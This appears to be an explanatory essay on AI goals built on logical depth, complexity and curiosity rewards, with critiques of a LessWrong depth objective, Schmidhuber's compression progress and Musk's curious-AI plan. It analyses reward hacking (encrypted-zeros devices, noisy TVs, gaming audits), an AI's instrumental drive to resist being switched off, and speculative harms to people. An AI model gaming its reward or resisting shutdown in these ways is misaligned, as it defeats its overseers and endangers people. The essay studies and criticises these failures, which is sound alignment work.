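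Solis relies instead on features that complexity scientists commonly look for, such as many interacting parts without central control, a flow of energy, self-organization and, according to most authorities, adaptation. Organisms, ecosystems and economies qualify as complex, but paintings, novels and microprocessors do not, and he gives them only the value that people attach to them. An alien looking at a Raphael, he suggests, would see a canvas with pigment.

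This list protects living things better than depth does, but Solis's reason for valuing them is weak. He argues that complex systems have intrinsic value because without them there would be no moral agents, and so no ethics. But being a precondition of something valuable is different from being valuable in itself. The Sun is also a precondition, and he sets it aside only because we can't affect it. He also says that the misery mosquitoes, malaria and smallpox cause outweighs their complexity. Here he relies on a consideration that his central value doesn't supply, as Vidal and Delahaye do with equal rights.

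### An objective function with humanity written into it

In 2014 a LessWrong user proposed a goal based on logical depth for a "supercontroller", a machine that is arbitrarily good at maximizing one explicitly coded function. The proposal, *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, followed a talk by Bostrom in Berkeley. The user wanted a function that would keep human history from ending, and left the creation of a utopia for later.

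The formulas use four quantities:

- *u* is a description of the universe at some future time.
- *h* is a description of humanity when the machine starts, including DNA, brains, culture and technology.
- *D*(*u*) is the logical depth of the universe.
- *D*(*u*/*h*) is its depth relative to humanity, which is the computing time still needed when a program can consult *h* for free.

The author began with a ratio:

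*f*(*u*) = *D*(*u*/*h*) / *D*(*u*)

The denominator, *D*(*u*), was meant to penalize computation that made no use of humanity. If the machine killed everyone and ran a fast puzzle-solver on their atoms, *D*(*u*) would rise, which should lower the score, but *D*(*u*/*h*) would rise too. If the universe contains no trace of humanity, *h* doesn't help compute it, so the two depths are equal and the ratio is 1. The author believed that the ratio always lies between 0 and 1, so such a universe would get the best possible score.

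A commenter named Manfred showed that the score could go even higher. Suppose Alice encrypts a deep message by combining it, digit by digit, with a long random string. The result looks like noise, which is shallow, to anyone without the string, but it is deep to someone who has the string, because the shortest explanation then includes the long computation behind the message. The author wrongly answered that a random string can't change an object's depth. Having the string makes a much shorter program possible, and that program is slow. If *h* contains enough random detail, a machine maximizing the ratio could use it to encrypt deep computations, making *D*(*u*/*h*) huge and *D*(*u*) tiny.

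During the discussion the author decided that the formula was wrong and tried adding humanity's own depth to the top:

(*D*(*h*) + *D*(*u*/*h*)) / *D*(*u*)

This was worse, because the score becomes enormous when *D*(*u*) is close to zero, as it is for a blank universe. The author then considered simply minimizing *D*(*u*/*h*), but saw that this could also flatten the world into something shallow. The last suggestion in the thread became the main proposal of a second post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*:

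*g*(*u*) = *D*(*u*) − *D*(*u*/*h*)

This is the computing time that *h* saves. It is large only if the universe is deep and humanity's record provides a shortcut to it. The author compares two futures of equal depth. In one, human life continues for a couple of thousand years, so the quickest way to compute the result is to start from *h*. In the other, self-copying machines have overwritten everything human, and *h* is no help. The human future scores higher, and the comparison is sound but limited.

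It leaves out other futures that do just as well. One way to compute *u* is to compute *h* first and then get from *h* to *u*, so *D*(*u*) can't be much larger than *D*(*h*) + *D*(*u*/*h*). The author states a rough version of this inequality in the first post. Subtracting *D*(*u*/*h*) from both sides gives

*g*(*u*) ≤ *D*(*h*), approximately.

The highest possible score is therefore roughly equal to the depth humanity had when the machine started, and the machine can reach it by storing *h* and doing nothing else. The table assumes that *D*(*h*) is 100 units and uses invented depths for five futures.

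| Future | *D*(*u*) | *D*(*u*/*h*) | First ratio | Second ratio | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only an archive of *h* remains | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| People live on | 150 | 50 | 0.33 | 1 | 100 |
| Frozen people, growing fractals | 1,100 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 1 | 100 |
| No trace of humanity, much computing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Blank universe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 101 | 0 |

With *g*, the machine has a reason not to erase humanity's record but no reason to prefer living people to an archive, because whatever people do later adds the same amount to both depths and cancels out. Bédard's version of depth would be worse. Under it, the depth of a universe that contains *h* is the larger of *D*(*h*) and *D*(*u*/*h*), so *g* falls as anything deep happens after the start, and the bare archive ranks highest.

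The first post allowed for replacing *h* with later records as history goes on. That would raise the ceiling, but a machine able to influence the records could then improve its score by getting any deep computation written into them.

### The objections and the author's replies

One commenter on the second post predicted that the supercontroller would hash *h* over and over and tile the universe with the result. A hash function scrambles a file of any size into a short string, and repeating it makes the string slow to compute. The author correctly replied that it mattered whether the result was random. A program can print a 256-bit string directly, without any reference to humanity, so a universe tiled with copies of that string is shallow and scores about zero. The machine could instead stretch *h* into a pattern longer than *h*, and the shortest program for the pattern might then have to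 produce *h* first. In that case the hashing time appears in both depths and cancels, which leaves the same 100 units as the archive. Either way, hashing doesn't raise the machine's score. But the commenter was right that a universe can depend on *h* without containing anything we value about humanity.

Another commenter imagined a machine that puts people in stasis pods and superheats the moon. The author correctly answered that heat produces randomness, which is shallow, then offered a better counterexample, in which the machine freezes humanity and grows fractal "grey goo", a mass of self-copying machines. The author estimated *D*(*u*/*h*) in this case at roughly *D*(*u*) − *D*(*h*), and was unsure what followed. Putting that estimate into the formula gives *g* = *D*(*h*), the maximum, so the objection succeeds. In the earlier thread, someone had asked why the machine would not scan every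 brain, lock the data in a secure facility and kill everyone. The author objected to starting afresh without using humanity's achievements, but compared safe storage to freezing the ill until a cure exists. The author thought such storage would still count as maintaining human existence, though few of the people stored would agree if nobody planned to wake them.

Manfred also objected that the machine might use people as parts of a computer, each mechanically following rules, with "not much fun" for those involved. The author replied that the answers to generic puzzles don't depend on the humanity of the people who solve them, so a factory of people solving them would gain little compared with a world in which everyone makes art about the human condition. Manfred saw no reason why the two worlds should differ predictably in depth. The author is right that the factory earns no extra credit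 under *g*, because the puzzles add equally to both depths, but the art earns none either. A commenter suggested that people might produce the most depth when in pain, because pain makes them think frantically. That depth would also earn no extra credit, so a machine maximizing *g* would have no reason to torture anyone to produce it, and no reason to stop someone else from doing so.

In a simpler test, a commenter saw no reason why the formula would rank a future in which he stubs his toe below one in which he doesn't. The author answered that the aim was survival, not comfort. The commenter replied, convincingly, that to preserve humanity, a function must rank our survival above every alternative that a powerful intelligence can invent, which is much harder than ranking two outcomes that differ only in a stubbed toe. He added that if the function doesn't improve human welfare in small ways,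 nobody can test it on a weak AI first.

The most damaging objection is that *h* provides almost all the protection. One commenter asked why, if the programmers can describe humanity, they shouldn't just tell the machine never to let what they have described cease to exist. The author replied that *h* can include everything that might matter, so nobody has to identify the human essence. The commenter pointed out that a direct instruction could use the same broad description. The author had no good answer, and the ceiling on *g* supports the commenter's point, since the machine can get the top score just by keeping *h*. Someone still has to write *h*, and another commenter argued that knowing what to include would already solve much of the problem of specifying human values. The author hoped that if AI improves slowly enough, people could correct omissions along the way. That is possible,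 but much of the safety would then come from the people making the corrections.

For readers who cared about a particular process, such as working out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer, the author proposed *g*\*. It replaces the shortest running time with a weighted average of the running times of all programs that produce *u*. The author suggested that the weights could reflect the programs' complexity. With the usual weighting, which halves with each additional bit of program, both averages are infinite, so the difference between them is undefined. For any string, some programs idle for an immense time before printing it, and the longest idling times grow much faster with program length than the weights shrink. Even by the author's account, *g*\* would favour the desired process "only marginally".

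The proposal is useful mainly because it gave exact formulas, which were then revised in public. Its goal was impersonal at first and became safer only when it was changed to refer to humanity. Even then, it protected a description of people rather than their lives.

### Would any superintelligence preserve complexity anyway?

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, an essay labelled as speculative, argues instead that preserving complexity is an instrumental goal, so a superintelligence would spare humanity even if its terminal goal were to make paperclips. In the essay's account, learning means compressing data into patterns, and better patterns give an agent more accurate beliefs, which help it achieve whatever it wants. The agent therefore needs complex things to learn from. Simulations teach it nothing new, because it already has the rules that generate them. Stars and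 gas planets are simple, so Earth and its civilization are the richest known source of new patterns. A paperclip maximizer that might one day meet a rival screwdriver maximizer would want every pattern it could find, and would leave humans alone to avoid contaminating the data.

The essay is right that knowledge helps with almost any goal, and that killing everyone would destroy information the machine could not recover. A cautious agent might well study people before doing anything irreversible. But this would protect humanity permanently only if further observation always remained worth more to the machine than anything else it could do with the same matter and energy, which the essay doesn't establish. Each additional year of watching people would probably teach the machine less about a war with a screwdriver maximizer, while the materials would remain just as useful for paperclips. Once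 its records were good enough, the machine could keep them and turn the planet into paperclips.

The claim about simulations is also too strong. An agent that knows the rules of chess doesn't automatically know the best moves, and it can learn a lot about them by playing against itself. Simulated games can't reveal unknown facts about the outside world, but the machine could learn many of those by running experiments and studying other planets.

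A commenter asked how likely it is that a free and flourishing human society is the best arrangement of molecules for producing useful surprises. Forced labour in "the creativity salt mines", a more compliant engineered species or a chaotic mechanism might do better. The essay's author replied that interference contaminates the data, much as training a language model on another model's output does. This reply works only if the machine's goal is to learn how undisturbed humans behave. If the goal is to learn how matter or minds work in general, interference is often the best method, which is why scientists run experiments.

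The essay cites environmentalism, the protection of Nicobar islanders from contact and the sterilization of Mars probes as evidence that advanced civilizations come to preserve complexity. Sterilizing probes does protect scientific data, but people protect islanders and wildlife partly because they care about them, and a paperclip maximizer would not care. The essay also ranks self-preservation above complexity, and under its argument humans are safe only while they don't threaten the machine's survival. People who had just built one superintelligence could build a second, so the machine might have reason to see them as a threat from the start.

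## Curiosity as a reward, and how it is satisfied cheaply

An agent could value learning for its own sake, whereas a paperclip maximizer would learn about the world only to make more paperclips. Researchers have built small programs of the first kind since 1990. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. An ordinary agent gets external reward, such as points in a game. A curious agent also gets intrinsic reward, which it calculates from its own predictions. Most researchers add intrinsic reward to help an agent find external reward, but an agent with curiosity as its terminal goal would get only intrinsic reward.

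### Three ways to reward learning

The simplest curious agent gets a reward when its predictions fail. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes the version he built in 1990, in which a neural network predicts the next sensory input and the reward is proportional to its error. One can measure the error in bits:

surprise = −log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability the agent had assigned to what it then saw. This version relies on a large error always being a chance to improve, an assumption Schmidhuber later called optimistic.

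A version from 1995 rewards information gain, which measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs:

gain = Σ *q*(*h*) log₂ [*q*(*h*) / *p*(*h*)]

The sum runs over the agent's hypotheses, where *p*(*h*) is the probability of each hypothesis before the observation and *q*(*h*) is its probability afterwards. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. It flips the coin and sees tails. It had given tails a probability of one quarter, so its surprise is 2 bits. It now knows that the coin is fair, a gain of 1 bit. Every later flip brings another bit of surprise but no gain, because the agent has nothing left to learn about the coin.

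Compression progress is the number of bits an agent saves in describing its past data when its model improves. The agent stores everything it has done and observed, and keeps working on a program that compresses this history. If *C* is the number of bits a model needs to reproduce the history, the reward for a new model is

*r* = *C*(old model, history) − *C*(new model, history)

The agent has to test both models on the same history. It can calculate *C*, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, because *C* depends on the agent's own compressor rather than the best possible one. The table gives rough figures for three sequences of a thousand binary digits.

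| What the agent sees | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Compression progress | Surprise from the next 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros, with the rule already known | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin flips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| A pattern it had not noticed | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for surprise would keep watching the coin flips forever, while one rewarded for progress would ignore them because no model can compress the record of outcomes. Schmidhuber compares a robot that sits in the dark with one that faces a screen of white noise. Neither would be rewarded for progress, because the first sees nothing new and the second sees nothing it can learn.

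### The noisy television

Researchers call the attraction to randomness the noisy TV problem. Burda and colleagues tested it in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They trained agents in 54 games and simulated environments, rewarding them only for prediction error. Many agents did well at games whose scores they never received, partly because losing sent them back to the familiar start. The researchers then put a television in a three-dimensional maze and let agents change the channel. The agents couldn't predict the next picture, so changing channels kept earning them reward. With the television there, they learned to reach the end of the maze much more slowly, though some got there after long training.

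Mittal and Gupta (2026) ran a similar test in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, using 24 families of learnable grid puzzles and 8 families of pure noise. A scheduler chose which family a model would practise next, and the researchers varied the reward that guided the choice. They measured compression progress as the improvement in the model's predictions on a fixed set of examples it never trained on. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

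| How the scheduler chose | Practice spent on noise | Accuracy on the puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 50.4% | 0.338 |
| Prediction error on learned features | 17.9% | 0.347 |
| All families equally | 25.0% | 0.376 |
| Compression progress | 21.9% | 0.387 |
| Learnable families only | 0% | 0.391 |

When rewarded for prediction error, the scheduler spent half its practice on noise, as the theory predicts. Rewarding compression progress worked better, but beat splitting practice equally by only about one percentage point of accuracy. Avoiding noise was not enough, since the scheduler avoided it best with the reward based on learned features and still produced a worse model than an equal split.

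Even noise allows a little progress at first, because a model has to learn the probability of each outcome. Mittal and Gupta prove that the total progress is finite. Once the model's average error equals the entropy of the noise, the model can't improve further.

### Science, music and jokes

Schmidhuber argues that the desire for compression progress explains much of what people do when they are not meeting other needs. On this view, a discovery is an unusually large improvement in compression. For example, Newton's law of gravity is a short formula that compresses the description of countless falling objects, and general relativity saves more bits by explaining small deviations from Newton's predictions.

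Listeners similarly prefer a song whose pattern they don't yet know but can quickly pick up. A song they have just heard ten times offers nothing new, and one with completely unfamiliar rhythms sounds like noise. Schmidhuber suggests that people who have studied twelve-tone music tend to like Schönberg more because they can find the regularities in his work. His web page on the theory, *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, also analyses the joke that "Four Big F's" drive all organisms: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. The last word breaks the pattern, so the listener needs extra bits to encode it, then saves those bits on seeing how it fits.

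These examples make the theory plausible, but most of them reinterpret familiar experiences after the fact. Schmidhuber calls the explanation informal and proposes experiments to test whether people enjoy a pattern most while their predictions are improving fastest. He cites one piece of direct evidence, a 2005 study where a measure of information gain explained some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier models. The theory also leaves out much of what people enjoy, such as a hot bath on a cold day or a song that recalls a first kiss, which he classes as external reward. An agent with only the intrinsic reward would have no reason to provide either.

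### What Schmidhuber proposed

The best-known version of his proposal comes from a critic. According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, Schmidhuber proposed at the 2009 Singularity Summit that an AI should get better and better at compressing what it senses, and presented this as the "best and most moral" goal it could have. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, said in a 2016 talk at Stanford that Schmidhuber had offered "the one true utility function". He was being sarcastic, as the transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, makes clear. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.)

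Schmidhuber's own writing supports part of this account, since he did describe a self-improving AI with curiosity as its only goal. His 2008 paper defines "optimal pure curiosity behavior" as choosing the actions that maximize the expected sum of all future intrinsic reward, with external reward set to zero. It then uses this sum as the utility function of a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will increase its utility. But neither the paper nor his web page claims that this goal is moral or safe. The web page gives the title of the 2009 talk as *Compression Progress: The Algorithmic Principle Behind Curiosity and Creativity*, and presents the theory as an account of fun, art and science. The paper says that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems given from outside, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that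 curiosity could "kill the cat".

The word "moral" may therefore be the critic's interpretation. Yudkowsky's objection does not depend on that word, because the objection applies to any powerful agent with this utility function.

### A billion zeros

Yudkowsky pointed out that an agent could build a device that encrypts a very simple message, shows the agent the result, and then reveals the key. Suppose the message is a billion zeros, the device picks a random 256-bit key, and the cipher program takes 10,000 bits.

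1. The device shows the agent a billion encrypted digits. They look like coin flips, so the agent needs a billion bits to store them.
2. The device reveals the key.
3. The agent replaces the record with a short description: a billion zeros, this cipher, this key. The description takes 10,000 bits for the cipher, 256 for the key and about 30 for the number of zeros, or 10,286 bits in all.
4. The agent's reward is 1,000,000,000 − 10,286 = 999,989,714 bits.

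The next round is even better for the agent, because it already has the cipher and needs only about 286 more bits. A laptop can encrypt a billion bits (125 megabytes) in under a second.

The device could save the agent more bits than any scientific career could. Schmidhuber estimates that a human lifetime lasts at most about 3 billion seconds and that the senses deliver roughly 100,000 bits per second. Even someone who understood everything they had ever seen or heard could therefore save no more than 300 trillion bits. At one key per second, the device would match that total in three and a half days, and the agent's compressed record of those days would take up about 11 megabytes.

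The agent can know exactly what the device does and still get the reward. Without the key it can't predict the digits, and a computer that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about 10⁵¹ years to find the right one. The string has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program produced it. It looks complex only to an agent with limited computing power, which is the kind of agent Schmidhuber's theory is about. He defines interesting data as data with a regularity that the agent doesn't yet know but can learn, and the encrypted zeros fit this definition. The definition also covers data the agent creates, because he wanted it to apply to artists.

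Adding up the rewards over a lifetime shows why the device does so well. Each time new data arrive, the agent pays to store them with its current model, and each time the model improves, it gets bits back. Over a life that starts with an empty record, the total is

lifetime reward = (bits the data cost on arrival) − (bits the whole history costs at the end)

The ideal data therefore take as many bits as possible to encode when they arrive and almost none later. Encrypted zeros fit this description almost perfectly, while scientific data fit it only to some extent. An agent that optimized hard for this reward would turn the matter it controls into transmitters of encrypted zeros and receivers to read them. It could score well even if no moral patients existed, and its score wouldn't fall if one suffered.

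Arbital attributes the oversight to how people search for options. Someone who asks what would maximize compression progress thinks first of good things that produce it, such as art and science, and doesn't look for a worthless option that produces more.

### Attempts to close the loophole

The device doesn't show that understanding has no value. Someone can value understanding for its own sake and still think the agent understands nothing important after reading the billionth zero. On that view, the formula is at fault, and the obvious response is to improve it.

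Refusing to reward surprises that the agent planned would also discourage useful experiments, which scientists plan because they expect to learn from them. We could subtract the progress the agent expected from the progress it makes, which would cancel the reward for the almost one billion bits it expects to save when it sees the key. But if the agent's forecasts are right on average, every action then has an expected reward of zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer a telescope to a blank wall.

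A narrower rule would exclude only secrets that the agent had arranged. The agent could then persuade someone else to build the device, or collect encrypted messages that already exist and obtain their keys. According to Arbital, patches in general can be expected to fail this way, because an agent that can't use its favourite option will often find a similar one that the ban doesn't cover. A strict enough rule would also exclude particle colliders, which produce data that would not otherwise exist.

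One could also judge the data by how well an ideal compressor would compress it, and such a compressor would compress the encrypted zeros at once. This standard is impossible to compute, and it would remove the reward for most of mathematics. Finding the short program behind the digits of pi is a real discovery, but it would earn no reward because an ideal compressor would have used that program from the beginning.

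Limiting the data to the natural world is more promising, provided that someone fixes the data in advance. Mittal and Gupta show what this achieves. Let *E* be the model's average prediction error on a fixed set of data that the agent can't choose or change. If the reward at each step is the fall in *E*, the steps cancel out:

(*E*₀ − *E*₁) + (*E*₁ − *E*₂) + … + (*E*ₜ₋₁ − *E*ₜ) = *E*₀ − *E*ₜ

The agent's total reward equals its real improvement, however it behaves along the way. Encrypted zeros would earn nothing, because they are not in the fixed set.

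Their experiments also show how easily the guarantee fails. When they scored progress on data the agent had selected, its total score was about 40 times its progress on the fixed set. When they rewarded improvement without penalizing decline, a model that alternated between a better and a worse state collected 1.42 units of reward, while its real performance changed by −0.07. A small test set was also vulnerable if the agent could check its score too often. An attacker that saw only the scores exceeded the safe limit in all 20 runs, but rounding the scores, or releasing only one, prevented this.

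One drawback of this repair is that the total reward is finite, so an agent that has learned all it can from the fixed data has nothing more to gain from the rest of the world. Until then, it might still convert the natural world into computers to extract the last few bits, because its score depends only on records of nature. Someone also has to choose which records count. Mittal and Gupta present their result as a condition on measurement, not as a guarantee of safety. The result assumes that the agent can't tamper with the test, but a very capable agent might find a way.

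### Curiosity in language models

Recent work on language models makes curiosity a much smaller part of the reward. *CDE* (2025) describes a training method that gives a model a bonus for answers whose words it had assigned low probabilities. The method caps the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward, because an unlimited bonus might encourage answers that are improbable but wrong.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2026) objects that such a bonus measures the variety of a model's output, not what the model has learned about the world. The paper argues that current language-model agents explore by chance, since a model's weights stay fixed while it works and only the text in front of it changes. To count as curious, an agent would have to predict how its environment responds, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions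 for what they are likely to teach it, and keep what it learned after the text is gone. Open-ended curiosity would also require it to choose its own questions. The dispute is partly about the word "curiosity", but the paper proposes concrete tests. For example, an agent should prefer the more informative of two equally useful actions, and lose that preference when researchers remove the curiosity signal.

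Few systems come close. Amayuelas and colleagues discuss WorldLLM, in which a language model writes hypotheses about a simulated environment and revises them as it acts. It worked best with plain prediction error as its reward. Rewarding learning progress, which is safer in theory, worked less well because progress was hard to estimate. They also describe AutoDiscovery, which queries a model for its confidence in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and uses the change to decide what to investigate next, though people still choose the data sets. In a 2026 study by Elmoznino and colleagues, an agent learned to seek out data from which a fixed language model would learn quickly, but the method worked only when the agent's actions did not change the environment, which excludes an agent that can build an encryption device.

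### Knowledge-seeking agents

The theory of knowledge-seeking agents describes what a perfect learner would do with unlimited computing power. Orseau began this work in 2011, and in 2013 he, Lattimore and Hutter extended it to worlds that involve chance. Their agent considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives each one a starting weight, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and plans its actions to learn as much as possible by some final time.

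*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares two versions of the curiosity reward. An entropy-seeking agent maximizes the total surprise it expects, and an information-seeking agent maximizes the information it expects to gain about which environment it is in. In a deterministic world, the two goals are the same. Suppose eight environments are equally likely, and an observation rules out all but two. The agent had given that observation a probability of one quarter, so its surprise is 2 bits, and narrowing eight possibilities to two also gains it 2 bits of information. The goals differ in a world with real chance, where the entropy-seeking agent gets distracted by noise, while the information-seeking agent stops watching a coin once it knows the odds.

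*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, meaning that in the long run their behaviour becomes as good as possible by their own standard. Knowledge-seeking agents have an advantage over reward-seeking ones because exploring is their whole task, so they don't have to keep deciding whether to explore or use what they already know.

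The encryption trick mostly fails on a perfect learner with unlimited computing power. Such an agent would work out the key from the first few hundred digits, so from a billion encrypted zeros it could learn at most the 256 bits of the key and a little about the device. But it could still collect trivial information. If it considers only deterministic environments, a disk filled with old coin flips is a long list of unknown facts, and each digit it reads gives it a full bit of information. If it also considers chance, it will soon treat the digits as noise and lose interest. Whether it collects trivia therefore depends on which hypotheses its designers allow. In both cases, the agent is indifferent to whether an informative experiment hurts anyone.

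### Agents that must try everything

Schmidhuber set aside the danger that curiosity might destroy an agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved a theorem about this danger in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021). The theorem applies to agents that seek external reward and explore so thoroughly that they are guaranteed to become optimal in the long run in any computable environment. In a dangerous world, such an agent will with probability 1 end up either destroyed or incapacitated. Being incapacitated roughly means losing power over what happens.

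Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.9 out of a possible 1 every day and has never pulled a certain lever. Some computable environment fits everything the agent has seen so far, and in that environment pulling the lever brings a reward of 1 every day from then on. An agent that never pulled the lever there would fall short forever, which would break the guarantee. So the agent must eventually pull the lever and, for the same reason, try every other untested course of action, including any that is fatal in the real world.

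The theorem needs two main assumptions. The guarantee must cover all computable environments, including those that involve chance, so that no amount of evidence rules out a hidden source of very high reward. The real environment must also never bring the agent close to the maximum reward, because the agent would then have little reason to explore. Many results in reinforcement learning avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake, which is reasonable for a video game that restarts but not for an agent acting in the world.

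The theorem does not directly cover knowledge-seeking agents, whose reward depends on their own beliefs. These agents have a reason to avoid actions they expect to be fatal to themselves, since a destroyed agent learns nothing, but this gives them no reason to avoid actions that are fatal only to others. The agents that the theorem does cover would try those actions too, because the argument about the lever applies no matter who would be killed. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent with a weaker guarantee, which explores only by letting a mentor act in its place and learns to do about as well as the mentor. This agent is safer only if the mentor knows which actions to avoid.

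## The argument that a curious AI would preserve humanity

A knowledge-seeking agent does not care whether its experiments hurt people, but it might still want people to exist so that it can learn about them. Elon Musk has based a plan for AI safety on this idea. He can try it at xAI, the company he launched in July 2023, which is now part of SpaceX and develops the Grok language models.

### Musk's argument

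Elon Musk said on television in April 2023 that he would build "a maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe", according to the encyclopedia article *Grok (chatbot)*. *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023) reports that he gave xAI the same purpose that July. He argued that a maximally curious AI would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is much more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He thought this was safer than programming morality into an AI, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes these remarks in a detailed reply, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

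Musk gave a fuller version in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Put in order, the argument has six steps.

1. AI will far exceed human intelligence, and humans will not be able to control it. They can still try to give it good values.
2. Its goal should be to understand the universe.
3. Understanding requires a mind that exists, is curious and, Musk thinks, is conscious. The AI will therefore preserve and spread intelligence, increasing its scope (the kinds of minds) as well as its scale (the amount).
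4. A curious mind will want to know where humanity is going, and will find a future with people more interesting than one with only rocks.
5. Eliminating humanity would free the resources for only a few more robots or solar cells, and would lose the information associated with humanity.
6. The AI will therefore keep humanity, and will want to see it grow.

Musk told Patel that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years, and that humans will eventually have less than 1% of all intelligence. He called it foolish to assume that anyone could control a million times more intelligence than humans have. He also said that he was giving probabilities, not certainties, and that an AI might not follow its mission.

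Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, reports that Musk repeated the first step in August 2026 to the staff of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had bought. Musk said that AI will inevitably become impossible to control, so SpaceX must build it before others do. Landymore objects that if nobody can control the result, it doesn't matter who builds it. Under the February argument, it matters because the builder may be able to choose the AI's values before losing control. The plan then depends on choosing the right values and getting the AI to adopt them.

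Some critics reject the first step because it assumes someone will build such an AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, quotes Rob Bensinger's reply that people can still call for an international ban on superintelligence.

### Whether understanding needs humans

Understanding the universe requires a mind, but not necessarily a human one. Mowshowitz points out that "understand the universe" can mean that humans come to understand it or that some mind does. Musk's remarks mostly fit the second meaning. He told Patel that it is good if intelligence continues, "ideally" including human intelligence. Fortune (2024) quotes his view that expanding the scope and scale of consciousness improves our understanding of reality. It also quotes a 2022 remark in which he hoped for more children and for digital consciousness. Mowshowitz stops short of calling him an advocate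 of succession, in which AI replaces humanity, because Musk would still prefer humans to survive.

The third step also gives the AI a reason to act against people. If it has to exist to understand anything, it has an instrumental goal of continuing to exist, and people are the beings most likely to try to switch it off. An AI strong enough to ignore such attempts would have little to fear from them, but a weaker one might act against people before they tried.

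Patel said that humans are trying to understand the universe, but they aren't expanding chimpanzees' territory. Musk replied that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have chosen to create protected zones for them. This example gives limited comfort. Chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests, and scientists experimented on captive ones for decades. People who protect chimpanzees often do so because they care about them, and curiosity alone would not lead an AI to care about humans.

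When Patel asked whether a protected zone was the best that humans could hope for, Musk said he would tell Grok "that's your daddy" and remind it to expand human consciousness. An AI that accepted this might well look after people, but out of obedience or something like family loyalty. Musk would have given it a second value that isn't part of the goal of understanding.

### More interesting than what?

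An agent that optimizes hard compares humanity with every other arrangement of matter it can think of. When Patel asked whether humans were really the most interesting collection of atoms, Musk answered that we are more interesting than rocks, and most people would agree. Patel replied that we are not as interesting as whatever the AI could turn us into.

Musk answered that scope matters as well as scale. He argued that many copies of the same robot are not very interesting, so eliminating humanity for a minuscule increase in their number would make no sense. This is a good reply to the fear of a galaxy full of identical machines. But Patel and Mowshowitz both point out that an AI could also make its machines differ from one another. Alexander asks what would happen if the AI found intelligent lizard-people more interesting than humans, perhaps after studying humans for a thousand years.

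Scope is also a better reason to keep some people than to keep all of them. If one more robot of a familiar type adds almost no scope, one more human among eight billion may not add much either. A small population chosen for its variety could provide most of the scope with a fraction of the resources.

It isn't clear what "interesting" means here. Alexander imagines that the most complex and unpredictable thing about people is how their fingerprints form, while their food culture follows from a few taste receptors. The AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge. An agent could satisfy even one of the best-known formal definitions of curiosity by decrypting endless zeros.

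Mowshowitz notes that Musk also switches between two goals, understanding the universe and observing interesting things. These can conflict, because things are often interesting when we don't yet understand them. An agent that wants to understand everything can make its task easier by simplifying the world. For such an agent, Mowshowitz writes, the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". An agent that wants interesting things to watch would have no reason to simplify the world, but it might make people's lives far more eventful than they would like.

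### What the AI would gain by removing humanity

Musk's argument about resources is stronger. All living human bodies together have less than one ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth, and only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output reaches our planet. But people also need a habitable planet, and the Earth contains about half the mass of the solar system's four rocky planets. Leaving it to humanity would make little difference to an AI that could reach other stars, but it might matter to one that was still confined to the solar system.

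We can estimate how long an AI might spare people if doing so means giving up only a little energy. Suppose that the AI could use all the Sun's energy, that what it learns is proportional to the energy it uses, and that sparing the Earth means giving up one two-billionth of that energy. It should then spare people for as long as they teach it more than one two-billionth of what it learns from everything else. At first, they would probably teach it far more than that. But if they began by teaching it as much as everything else combined, and that amount halved every century, it would fall below the threshold after 31 halvings, or about 3,100 years.

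The starting value and the rate of decline are invented. Musk could reply that the decline would never happen because people keep changing, but whatever they did next would still have to be informative enough to pass the test.

### Information, survival and welfare

Even if the AI stayed interested in humanity forever, it might not treat people well. Alexander remarks that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this rarely ends well for the flies. He lists several things that a curious AI might do:

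- It might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffers as a control group.
- It might keep people in tanks and poke at them to see what happens.
- It might make people happy, learn what happens, and move on. Scientists have kept colonies of contented rats, then gone back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown.
- It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, and then study simulations.

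Alexander suggests the simulations might be very crude, like the citizens of the computer game SimCity, who consist of little more than preferences about traffic. If the AI needed more detail, the simulated people might be conscious, but it wouldn't care whether they were. He predicts that the AI would scan everyone, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, run its simulations, and eventually take the Earth apart to build a giant particle accelerator.

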